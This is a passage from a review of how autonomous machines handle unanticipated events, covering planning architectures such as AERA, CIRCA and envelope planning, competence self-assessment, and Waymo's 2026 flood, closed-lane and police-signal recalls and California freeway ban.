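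One reply is to broaden **E** to include a general category of strange encounters, so that the designer does not have to describe every strange object. Suppose backing away lowers the pavement robot's success rate by half a percentage point in ordinary encounters, but lets it succeed in 60% of strange ones, where it would otherwise fail. The routine is then worth having if strange encounters make up more than about 0.8% of the total. This is an improvement, because instead of a list the designer needs only rough estimates of how common strange encounters are and how often backing away works in them. But both estimates are guesses about events for which nobody has data.

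The more environments a program with limited memory and time has to cope with, the worse it will usually do in the common ones. At the extreme, **E** contains every computable environment, as it does for AIXI, and the result depends on how the designer weights them.

### Adapting with insufficient knowledge

Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which does not require specifying **E** in advance. On this view, systems normally face situations outside their designers' descriptions, and they are judged by how they use the experience they have. However, the definition includes no quantity to maximise, so it sets no optimum and provides no way to rank two adaptive programs until someone chooses environments in which to compare them.

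*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, a system built on Wang's assumption. AERA is meant to work in environments that its designers know only partly, and to degrade gracefully, which means that it keeps pursuing its main goals when computing power or time runs short. Its designers expect only a "best effort" from it. AERA starts from a small "seed" of code containing a few goals and basic commands, then builds many small models, each of which links one pattern of events to another that should follow.

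When a prediction fails, or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, AERA looks for a possible cause in the events just before and makes a new model from it. This guess is crude because it treats whatever came just before as a candidate cause, but models that keep predicting badly lose influence and eventually disappear. The scheduler lets AERA degrade gracefully when overloaded. All reasoning consists of small jobs, each with a priority that depends on its urgency and its value for the system's goals. Low-priority jobs wait or get dropped, so the system gives up its less important goals and predictions first.

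In two experiments, a prototype called S1 watched two of its developers hold interviews in a simulated videoconference and then took over one of the roles. It watched for about two and a half minutes for a simple task in which the interviewer asks for blocks to be moved around a table, and for about 20 hours for an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words and no grammar supplied. Afterwards it made no errors in either role in either task.

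In one episode, S1 was the interviewer and the human deliberately gave unusually long answers, a situation S1 had never encountered. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted. No programmer had written a rule for this, but the pattern was familiar because S1 had earlier seen a human interviewer interrupt when time was running out.

This is good evidence of learning from a small seed, but weaker evidence about emergencies. Nivel and colleagues assume that the environment stays stable long enough for patterns to recur, and a system facing a tsunami on the coast road may not get a second example to learn from. Neither experiment tested graceful degradation, and the prototype did not use its ability to model and control its own computation. The architecture is also limited to missions that do not require strictly deterministic behaviour, which is a problem for designers who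 hope to use it eventually to control cars and power grids.

*The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) later restated the aim as "work on command". A factory system with this ability could stop assembling one product at any moment, receive the specification of another, and start assembling it without retraining. The paper treats generality as the degree to which a system can do this, but gives no measurements.

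### Measuring competence by uncertainty

A standard that cannot list the events in advance might still measure how much uncertainty a system can handle. *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments* (Müller, 2012) distinguishes the complexity of a task from the complexity of the environment. Industrial robots do complex tasks in simple environments, while animals do simpler tasks in complex ones. Müller argues that autonomy is useful only where designers have not fully anticipated the environment, and gives the Fukushima nuclear accident as an example. No robot at the time could deal with the inside of the reactor unless someone could specify beforehand what it looked like.

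Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, apply this to measuring progress. They criticise contests such as robot football and the driverless-car races run by DARPA, the US military research agency, because a team can win with tricks that work only for that task. They would instead count a system as better if it copes with more variation in lighting, distance, size and time limits. They would also count it as progress if a system moves from simulation to the real world, works in different media (such as water as well as air) or works among other agents.

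This is a sensible correction, since one successful run is weak evidence of how a system will perform when conditions change. But it doesn't provide a scale, because Gomila and Müller don't specify how much extra darkness is equivalent to a shorter time limit. Designers also already know that lighting and distance can vary, so a system could handle all of these variations and still fail on lava. Examiners could reduce this problem by keeping some test conditions secret from the designers, which would at least test the system on events that one group of people failed to foresee.

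### Systems that estimate their own limits

A designer's description of the context is fixed when the machine leaves the factory, but the machine can refine it during use. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, put this into the planning model itself. For every step, the planner chooses both an action and one of four levels of autonomy:

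- a human performs the action
- the robot asks for approval first
- the robot acts while a human watches and can override it
- the robot acts alone

Each level of autonomy has a cost, which includes the human's effort. The planner also estimates how the human will respond. If the robot asks before opening a door, for example, the planner multiplies the probability of approval by the probability that the door then opens, and assumes a refusal leaves the robot where it is. It updates these estimates with every response. The robot needs a human's permission before it tries a level that its current rules forbid.

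Basich and colleagues tested this in simulation. A campus delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors, without knowing which doors it could open alone. In the first episode, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions and performed 41.7% alone. By episode 150, it no longer asked for approval, performed 87.5% of its actions alone and left 12.5% to a human. When the task stayed the same, the robot needed about 275 human responses to choose the best level of autonomy in nearly all the states it could reach. When tasks were random, it needed about 375 to do so in nearly all states across the campus. A simulated car learning to pass an obstacle in its lane chose the best level in almost 90% of states after fewer than 60 responses.

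These numbers measure agreement with the human supervisor. Basich and colleagues define competence as the most efficient level of autonomy given how the human actually responds, so a supervisor who misjudges the robot changes its competence under this definition. The human may also use information that the robot's model lacks. If the robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and its model does not distinguish them, the human's correct responses will look random under that model. The robot will then use a low level of autonomy, which is inefficient but reasonably safe.

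A follow-up paper, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), uses this apparent randomness to find the missing information. When the robot has met a situation at least 30 times and still cannot predict the human's response, the software searches the sensor features that the planner has ignored. It picks the one that correlates best with the responses, and keeps it if it improves predictions on data held back for checking. In simulation, the robot found that visibility mattered at crossings, and that size and opening mechanism mattered for doors. It was not misled by door colour, which matched door size perfectly in one building.

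With random tasks, the improved robot chose the right level in nearly 100% of states, while the original version gained only a few percentage points. But when the task was always the same, the improved robot found no missing feature for crossings because it used only one crossing. The method could help a car that has tyre tracks in its camera image but does not use them. But it needs dozens of encounters and cannot find a feature that the sensors do not record.

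A robot in an unfamiliar setting can at least recognise that it has no estimate of its competence there. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) describes a robot that asks a human about its competence when it enters an unfamiliar corridor. The human confirms that the robot can detect people there, and the robot applies the answer to similar corridors. It asks again in a lab room and learns that it cannot detect the people inside.

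A system can also estimate its limits by calculation. Israelsen and colleagues call this machine self-confidence and divide it into five indicators:

1. whether the expected outcomes meet a standard set by the evaluator
2. whether the planning software is good enough for the task
3. whether the model and data are valid
4. whether the system's objectives match what the user wants
5. how well it has done in the past

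One example is a truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. The truck's software simulates the journey many times and compares the spread of results with the standard. A dispatcher can then decide whether to send the truck.

Israelsen and colleagues have working methods for only the outcome and planning-software indicators, which behaved as intended in simulations. They have no working method for assessing the validity of the model, the indicator that matters most for unanticipated events. If the truck's model doesn't include floods, its simulated journeys won't either, so it may report high confidence on a flooded road.

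In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) have the software recheck its confidence during the journey. A fast statistical test compares observations with the model's predictions and triggers a new assessment only when one seems necessary, which saves computation. They demonstrated this on a simulated delivery task. A mismatch may mean that the model is wrong, but a new estimate from the same wrong model is of little use, so the truck may do better to stop or ask for help.

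## Dividing the problem into subclasses

Even a narrow context can contain far more situations than a machine can plan for. Engineers often respond with problem sub-classing, which divides a problem that is too hard to solve in general into classes that a machine can recognise and handle with little computation. They may restrict the planning problem to a type with a fast algorithm, plan only for the states the machine is likely to reach, or sort the states the plan does not cover by the response each one needs.

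### Planning problems with a fast algorithm

Planning is intractable in general partly because Bylander's hard cases allow almost any combination of actions. In the early 1990s, researchers at Linköping University in Sweden looked for restrictions that make planning fast and that some industrial problems meet anyway. *Planning in Polynomial Time* sets out their strategy, which was to start with a small tractable class and extend it step by step. Their first class, SAS-PUBS, describes the world with variables, such as the position of a valve, and has four restrictions:

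1. Only one action can give a variable a particular value, so there is only one way to open a given valve.
2. Each action changes just one variable.
3. Each variable has only two values.
4. If several actions depend on a variable that they do not change, they all need it to have the same value.

For problems in this class, the planner always finds a plan if one exists, in time that grows with the cube of the number of variables. With 100 variables, it takes about a million steps, although there are about 10³⁰ states. *On the planning problem in sequential control* (Klein and Backstrom, 1991) presents the class as part of sequential control, a common industrial task in which a controller takes machinery through a series of steps. Recognising the class also takes little computation, because a program can check the restrictions by reading through the list of actions.

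However, the restrictions exclude many problems. A delivery robot violates the fourth restriction if it needs a door open to drive through and closed to reach a charger behind it. The first restriction is a particular problem in emergencies because it rules out backups. For example, an aircraft that can lower its landing gear with either a hydraulic system or a hand crank has two actions with the same effect.

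*Complexity Results for SAS+ Planning* (Bäckström and Nebel, 1993) works out which of the restrictions are necessary. A planner that has to find the shortest plan can drop only the third. If any plan will do, as is usual in an emergency, it can also drop the first, which rules out backups. However, *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* describes the classifications from this line of research as mostly "very coarse", and a problem outside the tractable classes may still be easy.

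An unanticipated event can also move a problem out of its class. If a leak connects two tanks, an action that used to change the level in one tank now changes the level in both. The planner still runs fast, but its plans may no longer work, because its list of actions describes the plant without the leak.

### Planning for the states a machine is likely to reach

Envelope planning keeps the problem general but solves only part of it. Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues (1993), in *Planning With Deadlines in Stochastic Domains*, assume that the planner has a full list of states and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Instead of building a universal plan, their planner chooses actions only for a small set of states, the envelope, and enlarges it as time allows:

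1. It searches from the starting state for a chain of likely outcomes that leads to the goal. The states in this chain are the first envelope.
2. It adds an artificial state called "out", which stands for everything outside the envelope and has a fixed cost.
3. It computes the best policy for the envelope.
4. It simulates this policy to find the outside states that the robot would most often stray into, adds the likeliest of them to the envelope, and goes back to step 3.

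The probability of leaving the envelope when taking action a in state s is

Pr(s, a, out) = 1 − Σ Pr(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′ in the envelope. When the deadline comes, the planner returns its latest policy, which makes it an anytime algorithm. A robot that ends up outside the envelope uses a default reflex or, if there is time, plans again.

In one example, a robot has to cross a floor with a stairwell. The floor has 166 locations and the robot can face four ways, which makes 664 states. Moves and turns succeed about 80% of the time, and otherwise the robot may overshoot or slip sideways. The first envelope does not include the stairwell, so the first policy sends the robot along the shortest path, right past it. Once the envelope includes the stairwell, the policy steers the robot around it on the north side, the only side from which the robot can fall in. Once the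 envelope includes all the surrounding states, the policy sends the robot on a longer but safer route past the sides with barriers.

The change comes from how the planner scores a fall down the stairs. Each step has a penalty of 1 until the robot reaches the goal, and the planner multiplies penalties by 0.999999 for each step into the future. At first, a fall counts only as leaving the envelope, which has a penalty of 4,000. Once the stairwell is in the envelope, the planner can calculate the penalty for being stuck there forever, which is 1 / (1 − 0.999999), or a million.

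Dean and colleagues compared envelope planning with computing the best policy for the whole domain, in 620 runs with random starting points and goals. On average, envelope planning produced a good policy early, and it typically came close to the optimum before the full computation did. It decided how many states to add in each round using statistics from 1.6 million data points gathered beforehand in the same domain. The comparison does not count that preparation, but the statistics were probably not essential, because simpler rules, such as adding every neighbouring state each time, also did fairly well.

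*Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains*, a longer paper by Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, lists three informal conditions that make an environment suitable for the method: plausible solutions are easy to find, each state leads to only a few others, and nearby states have similar values. Ordinary navigation generally meets these conditions, but mazes do not. If there is only one path to the goal, the method's first step has to solve the whole problem. Adding states helps only if the robot can recover from them.

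Likelihood is a questionable guide to rare dangers. The planner soon found the stairwell because it was right next to the shortest path, but a danger to which the model assigns a very low probability may not enter the envelope before the deadline. Atkins, Durfee and Shin object in *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* that with a short deadline the envelope may contain an inadequate set of states.

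### How CIRCA builds a plan

CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture, puts avoiding failure ahead of reaching the goal. *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995) splits the work between two subsystems on separate processors. One contains a planner, which may take as long as it needs. The other only runs the current plan in a fixed loop, so its timing is predictable.

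The plan consists of test-action pairs that run in a loop. In the main example, a simulated robot arm takes parts off a conveyor belt and packs them into a box. One pair tests whether the gripper holds a rectangular part and, if so, puts the part in the box. The test takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5 seconds, and the loop must return to this pair at least every 11.2 seconds. In the worst case, the gripper closes on the part just after the test has started, and the arm finishes packing it 11.2 + 2.7 = 13.9 seconds later.

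CIRCA's planner works through the following steps:

1. It starts from the initial states and adds every state that can follow from them, whether through the machine's own actions or through outside events and the passage of time.
2. If a state could lead to failure, such as a part falling off the belt, the planner chooses an action that prevents it. It also calculates how soon the action must happen to be sure of coming before the failure.
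3. In other states, it may choose an action that leads towards the goal. It is satisfied with a single path to the goal, as long as it has prevented failure everywhere else.
4. A scheduler tries to fit all the guaranteed actions into one repeating loop. If they do not fit, the planner tries other actions.
5. If that fails too, later versions of the planner drop the least likely states, together with the actions that only those states require, and try again.

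While the planner works on the next plan, the loop keeps the machine safe with the current one. If a part with an unfamiliar shape arrives, the arm puts it on a nearby table, and the planner works out how to pack it. The arm can do this because the designers expected unfamiliar shapes, even if they did not know which ones. Musliner and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees depend on the accuracy of the model of the environment.

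### Dropping the least likely states

Atkins (1999), in *Plan Generation and Hard Real-Time Execution with Application to Safe, Autonomous Flight*, gives an example of the last step. An aircraft has to avoid other traffic, stay on course and, in rare cases, avoid a tornado. The tornado task takes up to 4,150 time units and has to run at least every 9,000. Correcting the course takes up to 5,325, so a loop containing both tasks could take 9,475 units, which exceeds the 9,000 limit. The scheduler recommends ignoring states at the tornado's probability level, 0.057. The planner then stops planning for the tornado, and the remaining tasks fit into the loop.

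A probability of 0.057 is about one in 18, which is high for a tornado. The number is only an illustration, but it shows a weakness in the method, which sets the threshold by what the computer has time for and not by how much risk is acceptable. Atkins puts no upper limit on the threshold, so the planner can always produce a plan that fits by ignoring more states. Atkins suggests that a future version should decide whether to refuse to start if it would have to ignore too many states.

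The probabilities are also rough. The chance of reaching a state depends on how long the machine stays in the previous one, which in turn depends on the schedule. The planner has to approximate because the schedule does not exist until the plan is finished. Users also have to supply a curve showing how the probability of each outside event changes over time. Atkins and colleagues admit that with a more complex model they would "probably still be building our knowledge base".

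Musliner and Krebsbach (1996), in *Planning for Murphy's Law*, take the opposite view. They argue that if a failure is unacceptable, its probability does not matter, and the planner must block every possible path to it. This removes the need for probabilities that nobody can estimate well, and it seems right for a conveyor belt with a handful of hazards. But if the computer is too slow to block every path, a planner required to do so cannot produce a safe plan. It is then better to ignore an unlikely hazard, such as a tornado, than a more likely one, such as other aircraft.

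### Sorting the states that the plan misses

A CIRCA plan can therefore meet states it does not cover. In *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, Atkins and Durfee divide the states of the world into classes according to what the plan can do about them:

- Handled states are those in which the plan prevents failure and can still reach the goal.
- Dead-end states are safe, but the current plan offers no way from them to the goal. A dead end is "by necessity" if no available action would help, and "by choice" if the planner simply did not include one.
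- Removed states are the unlikely ones that the planner dropped to make the schedule fit.
- Imminent-failure states are ones that the planner considered unreachable, or chose to ignore, and from which a single known event leads to failure.
- Unmodelled states differ from the others in some feature that the model does not contain.

Atkins gives examples from aviation. An arriving aircraft whose gate is occupied is in a dead end by necessity. If an aircraft relies on air traffic control to keep others away, its model doesn't include how another plane could get onto a collision course with it. If another plane does get onto a collision course, the aircraft is in an imminent-failure state, provided its model includes the fact that collisions are fatal.

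Some states fit none of these classes, because they are in the model but the planner considered them neither reachable nor dangerous. CIRCA does not look for them. From such a state, the machine may return to a state that the plan handles, enter an imminent-failure state, or stay safe forever without reaching its goal.

### Building cheap tests

A machine that devotes all its time to its plan will not notice that it has left the plan behind. CIRCA's planner therefore adds test-action pairs whose only purpose is to detect dead-end, removed and imminent-failure states. It first makes a list of the states in each class:

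- For dead ends, it follows the links from every state in the plan and lists those that never lead to the goal.
- For removed states, it repeats the expansion with the unlikely events put back in, and lists the states that are new.
- For imminent failures, it takes the conditions under which each known failure occurs, lists every state that meets them, and deletes the ones it has already planned for.

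Comparing the current state with every entry on these lists would take too long, since the tests run repeatedly. So the planner passes each list to ID3, a program that learns decision trees from examples, using the states on the list as positive examples and states from the plan as negative ones. ID3 splits the examples by the feature that best separates the two groups, then repeats this within each part until every part contains only one kind of example. If the landing gear is up in all the states on the list and down in all the states in the plan, the tree only has to test whether the gear is up.

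The tests take little computation to run but can take a lot to build. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features, and a crash requires only that two of them have certain values. The other 18 can take any values, so the list has up to 262,144 states. Atkins and Durfee hoped to use a random sample of such lists instead, which would make the test less accurate.

In an earlier version of the paper, Atkins and Durfee considered a single alarm for anything outside the plan. This would be simpler, but ID3 needs positive examples, so the planner would have to list every state that the model can describe, which could take prohibitively long. ID3's tests also have to be right only for the states on the two lists, so whether they raise an alarm in any other state depends on chance. Learned novelty detectors, which later sections cover, try to work without such lists.

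### Replanning while the aircraft keeps flying

When a test is positive, the real-time subsystem sends the values of all the features to the planner. The planner picks a goal that is still possible from the current state, such as flying another circuit instead of landing. The aircraft will be somewhere else by the time the new plan is ready, so the planner works out every state that the aircraft could reach in the meantime under the old plan, and builds a new plan that is valid from all of them.

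In this version of CIRCA, all three classes lead to the same response. The classes determine how the planner builds its tests, but not yet what the machine does about a positive one. Atkins changed this in the thesis. If the aircraft is in no immediate danger, the planner makes a new plan as before. If failure could come quickly, the machine retrieves a contingency plan made in advance, which may only buy time until the planner finishes. Retrieval is certain to be fast enough if

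minΔ(s) ≥ t_d + n × t_max + t_over

where minΔ(s) is the shortest time in which state s could lead to failure, t_d is the longest time that detection takes, n is the number of stored plans to search, t_max is the longest time needed to check one of them, and t_over is the time it takes to start the new plan.

Suppose detection takes up to a second, checking each plan takes 5 milliseconds, and starting the right one takes a tenth of a second. With 40 stored plans, the machine responds within 1.3 seconds. With 1,000, it covers more emergencies but may take 6.1 seconds. Atkins has the planner prepare for dangerous removed states first and imminent failures second, because removed states have at least a small probability in the model. The machine searches the plans in the same order. If the condition does not hold for some state, CIRCA still tries to respond in time but cannot guarantee it.

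### Seven landings in a simulator

Atkins and Durfee tested detection and replanning, without stored contingency plans, on a simulated F-16. CIRCA flew a circuit from take-off to landing, sending commands to a simple controller that held the altitude and heading. The landing gear retracted just after the final approach began. The right reaction was to break off the landing, fly another circuit and try to lower the gear. The runs differed in whether detection was on, whether the planner's model allowed for the gear retracting, and whether the model contained an action to lower the gear again.

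| Run | Model allows for gear retracting | Action to lower gear | Class detected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Not applicable | Detection off | Lands with gear up and crashes |
| 2 | Yes | Not applicable | Detection off | Flies straight ahead until out of fuel and crashes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Dead end by necessity | Flies circuits until out of fuel and crashes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Dead end by necessity | Gear happens to lock during another circuit; lands |
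| 5 | Yes | Yes | Dead end by choice | Lowers gear during another circuit; lands |
| 6 | Yes, but unlikely | Yes, but slow | Removed | Lowers gear during another circuit; lands |
| 7 | No | Yes | Imminent failure | Lowers gear during another circuit; lands |

Both runs without detection ended in a crash, and four of the five with detection ended in a landing. But run 4 had the same settings as run 3, and the aircraft landed only because the gear locked by itself.

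Run 7 is the most relevant to unanticipated events. The model included no way for the gear to retract, so the planner had no reason to include an action for it. But the model did include the rule that landing with the gear up is a crash, which was enough to build a test. When the gear retracted, the test detected it, and the new plan lowered the gear. In run 1, the model also included no way for the gear to retract, but detection was off, and the aircraft landed on its belly.

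These runs show that the whole process, from detection to a new plan, works for each of the three classes, but they give very little evidence of how often it would work. Each combination of settings had only one or two runs, and the test designers chose an emergency for which the model already had a feature, a failure rule and, in three runs, a remedy. Atkins and Durfee report similar results for traffic on a collision course, but that was just as simple to model. The runs did not measure false alarms or include two problems at once.

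Runs 2 and 3 also reveal a gap in the model. The planner treated holding altitude with the gear up as a safe dead end, where the aircraft could stay indefinitely. But the features that Atkins and Durfee list do not include fuel. An aircraft that circles until its tank is empty is in an unmodelled state, so the planner was wrong to treat holding altitude as safe.

Atkins and Durfee concede that their method can't handle unmodelled states, because the planner would first need a way to discover new features. Basich and colleagues try to discover them by searching through ignored sensor readings, but their method needs dozens of encounters, and a pilot with retracted landing gear has only one. Atkins and Durfee also concede that replanning may finish too late. In their experiments, they assumed that the aircraft was high enough and far enough from the runway to receive the new plan before hitting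 the ground.

### Classifying an object by its properties

CIRCA's most useful test in these runs checks whether the gear is up, regardless of how it got there, so it can detect danger without identifying the cause. The same idea can help with unfamiliar objects. Marron and colleagues recommend classifying them by property, a method Jeffrey Parsons and Yair Wand proposed for databases in 2000.

Parsons and Wand describe objects and classes separately, both in terms of properties. The software can then record an object by whatever properties it observes, without first assigning it to a known class, and check at any time which classes it fits. For example, Marron and colleagues define a "dangerous species" as any living thing that has big eyes, has big teeth or can crawl. A robot that meets something crawling can classify it as dangerous and apply a rule such as "get away from danger", even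 if the robot has no class for snakes.

This would have addressed one of the faults in the Tempe crash, which was that Uber's software lost an object's tracking history each time it changed the object's label. If the software had tied past positions to the object instead of the label, it could have kept them and predicted from the movement alone that something was crossing into the car's lane.

Different machines can also classify the same object differently. For example, a lorry could class a low kerb as passable and a small delivery robot could class it as an obstacle, although both record the same height. *An Information Model Based on Classification Theory* describes a related data model in which users can classify the same objects according to their needs.

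There is little evidence that the method works in autonomous systems. Marron and colleagues used the snake as an illustration and did not test the method on a machine. The method also shifts part of the difficulty to the sensors, which have to detect the properties reliably, and to whoever chooses which properties indicate danger. A class broad enough to include unknown dangers will also include harmless things. A crawling baby, for instance, meets the definition of a dangerous species. That mistake does little harm if the robot responds by slowing down and keeping its distance, but more if it brakes hard in traffic.

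## Operating limits in driverless cars

In SAE International's J3016 standard, a driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, including the roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo runs taxis at Level 4 of the standard, which means the car does all the driving inside its domain and has to bring itself to a safe stop if it cannot continue. A Level 5 car would be able to drive in any conditions a competent human can manage.

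Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's public utilities regulator, describes the operating conditions that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved for its cars in November 2025. They include all roads from driveways to freeways, all speed limits, all hours of the day, and all rain and fog. The only weather excluded is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo may narrow these limits for some or all of its cars at any time, for example during a storm. A car that meets conditions outside the current limits should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the car is usually stopped.

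A wide operating domain can include situations the car was not designed to handle. A domain that covers freeways also covers a freeway with one lane coned off, and one that covers streets in the rain also covers a flooded street. Companies also tend to define domains by conditions they can check before a trip, such as the route and the forecast, but a row of cones may appear mid-trip.

### Known and unknown hazards

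ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with the harm a car can do when none of its parts has broken. Engineers who use it sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. The examples here are only illustrations:

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | The car stops at a red light | The car meets a carnival float, which nobody tested, and waits behind it as it would behind a lorry |
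| Hazardous | The car detects deep water but does not stop | The car drives through a gap in a line of cones, in a layout that nobody tested |

Engineers test driverless cars to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios they don't know about. They analyse the sensors' weaknesses, vary the conditions in simulation and drive on real roads. When they find a hazardous scenario, they can change the software or keep the car away from places where the scenario occurs. The standard requires them to make a reasoned case that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but it does not require them to find every hazardous scenario.

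It takes a lot of driving to show that a driverless car is safe against rare events. If an event has not happened in N miles of driving, its true rate is below about 3/N per mile, with 95% confidence. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that its cars cause fewer than one per 100 million miles. It would arguably have to start the count again after a major software change.

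Engineers also cannot easily know how many kinds of hazard remain. Suppose a car meets an unanticipated hazard every 10,000 miles, and engineers perfectly fix each kind the first time it appears. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds, about 63% of them will have appeared after 10 million miles, and the car will then meet an unfixed one about every 27,000 miles. If there are 100,000 kinds, the car will meet about 1,000 hazards over the same distance, nearly all of different kinds, and fixing them will lower the rate by only about 1%.

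Testers can estimate the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind with a formula that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed. They divide the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the total number of surprises so far. The result is about 37% with 1,000 kinds and 99% with 100,000. But someone has to decide when two surprises are of the same kind, which can be hard, as Waymo's recalls show.

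### Standing water on faster roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo reported the event to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo wrote that on faster roads, its cars "may slow but not stop" for such water because of the defect. The report does not explain why the software made the car continue.

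Unlike a car with no category for a tsunami, Waymo's car sensed the flood water and categorised it as a possible danger. The only problem was that this categorisation did not make the car stop.

Waymo narrowed its operating limits the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. Waymo owns all the cars and could apply the limits without calling them in. The permanent fix was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

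The interim limit works only if Waymo can predict where water will collect, since it does not make the car any better at handling water. It also keeps cars off many roads that stay dry.

### Closed freeway lanes

The closed-lane problem has a longer history. The account up to July comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The account of the autumn comes from *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which describe the later filing, 26E086.

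| Date in 2026 | Events | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Restricts freeway driving until it has improved awareness of closures and the response to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | None listed | Updates the software; starts to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
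| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Updates the software again on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed | Later stops freeway driving in all its markets |

In the May events, the cars drove between cones that marked the adjacent lane as closed. Waymo says this happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Fixing the first fault requires changing how the software ranks dangers, while fixing the second requires better perception.

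The June software addressed both faults. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which is useful because the measure works even when the detection is uncertain. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones, and expanded what remote assistance could do if a car entered one. In remote assistance, a person at a distance responds to a vehicle's request for information. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, the ones capable of driverless freeway operation.

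The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the entire driverless fleet. The defect, which Wilkins quotes as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, suggests that at least part of the June problem remained. The 6 November update was supposed to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three cars entered such lanes three days later. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a fix. Until it has one, it is keeping its driverless cars off freeways altogether.

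### Police officers who direct traffic

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, 19 November, also for 4,488 vehicles. It concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, and Claims Journal mentions no interim limit on where the cars could drive.

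The software most likely stopped following the signal once it could no longer detect the officer. If so, the fault resembles the lost tracking history in the Tempe crash. It also resembles the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too early, since in both Waymo cases the software needed to keep a record of why the car had stopped.

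In another incident with police, on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break that the California Highway Patrol was running on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, which opens a gap for crews to clear debris or a crash.

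Hogan was new to California and didn't know what a traffic break was when first encountering one, but slowed down and stayed behind. Waymo's June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but the filing describes this improvement only for a car that detects it may be in a construction zone, so it may well not apply to a traffic break on an open freeway.

### California's freeway ban

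The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The spokesperson cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, as well as the traffic break the next day.

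A DMV spokesperson said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" in response to the May events. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the deficiencies. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards, and has set no timetable.

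Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the encounters "largely isolated incidents". It also paused driverless freeway trips in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Trips on ordinary streets continued.

### Repairing one class at a time

Waymo's engineers knew by June that their cars entered closed freeway lanes, so an undiscovered hazard cannot fully explain the autumn entries. In the terms of ISO 21448, the scenario had changed from unknown hazardous to known hazardous.

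Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, had criticised this approach in June in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. Koopman counted three problems for which Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and then had more incidents: floods, school buses and construction zones. Koopman concluded that temporary operating limits are hard to get right because no company can track every hazard as it arises.

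The autumn events strengthen that argument. The regulator also opened a new inquiry in November into whether the earlier update for school buses had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo announced that it had deployed the fix.

How much the June software helped is still unclear. There were 13 entries in 38 days in April and May, and 11 incidents in 40 days in the autumn. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its fleet has since grown. Without the freeway mileage for each period, readers cannot tell from these counts whether entries became rarer per mile.

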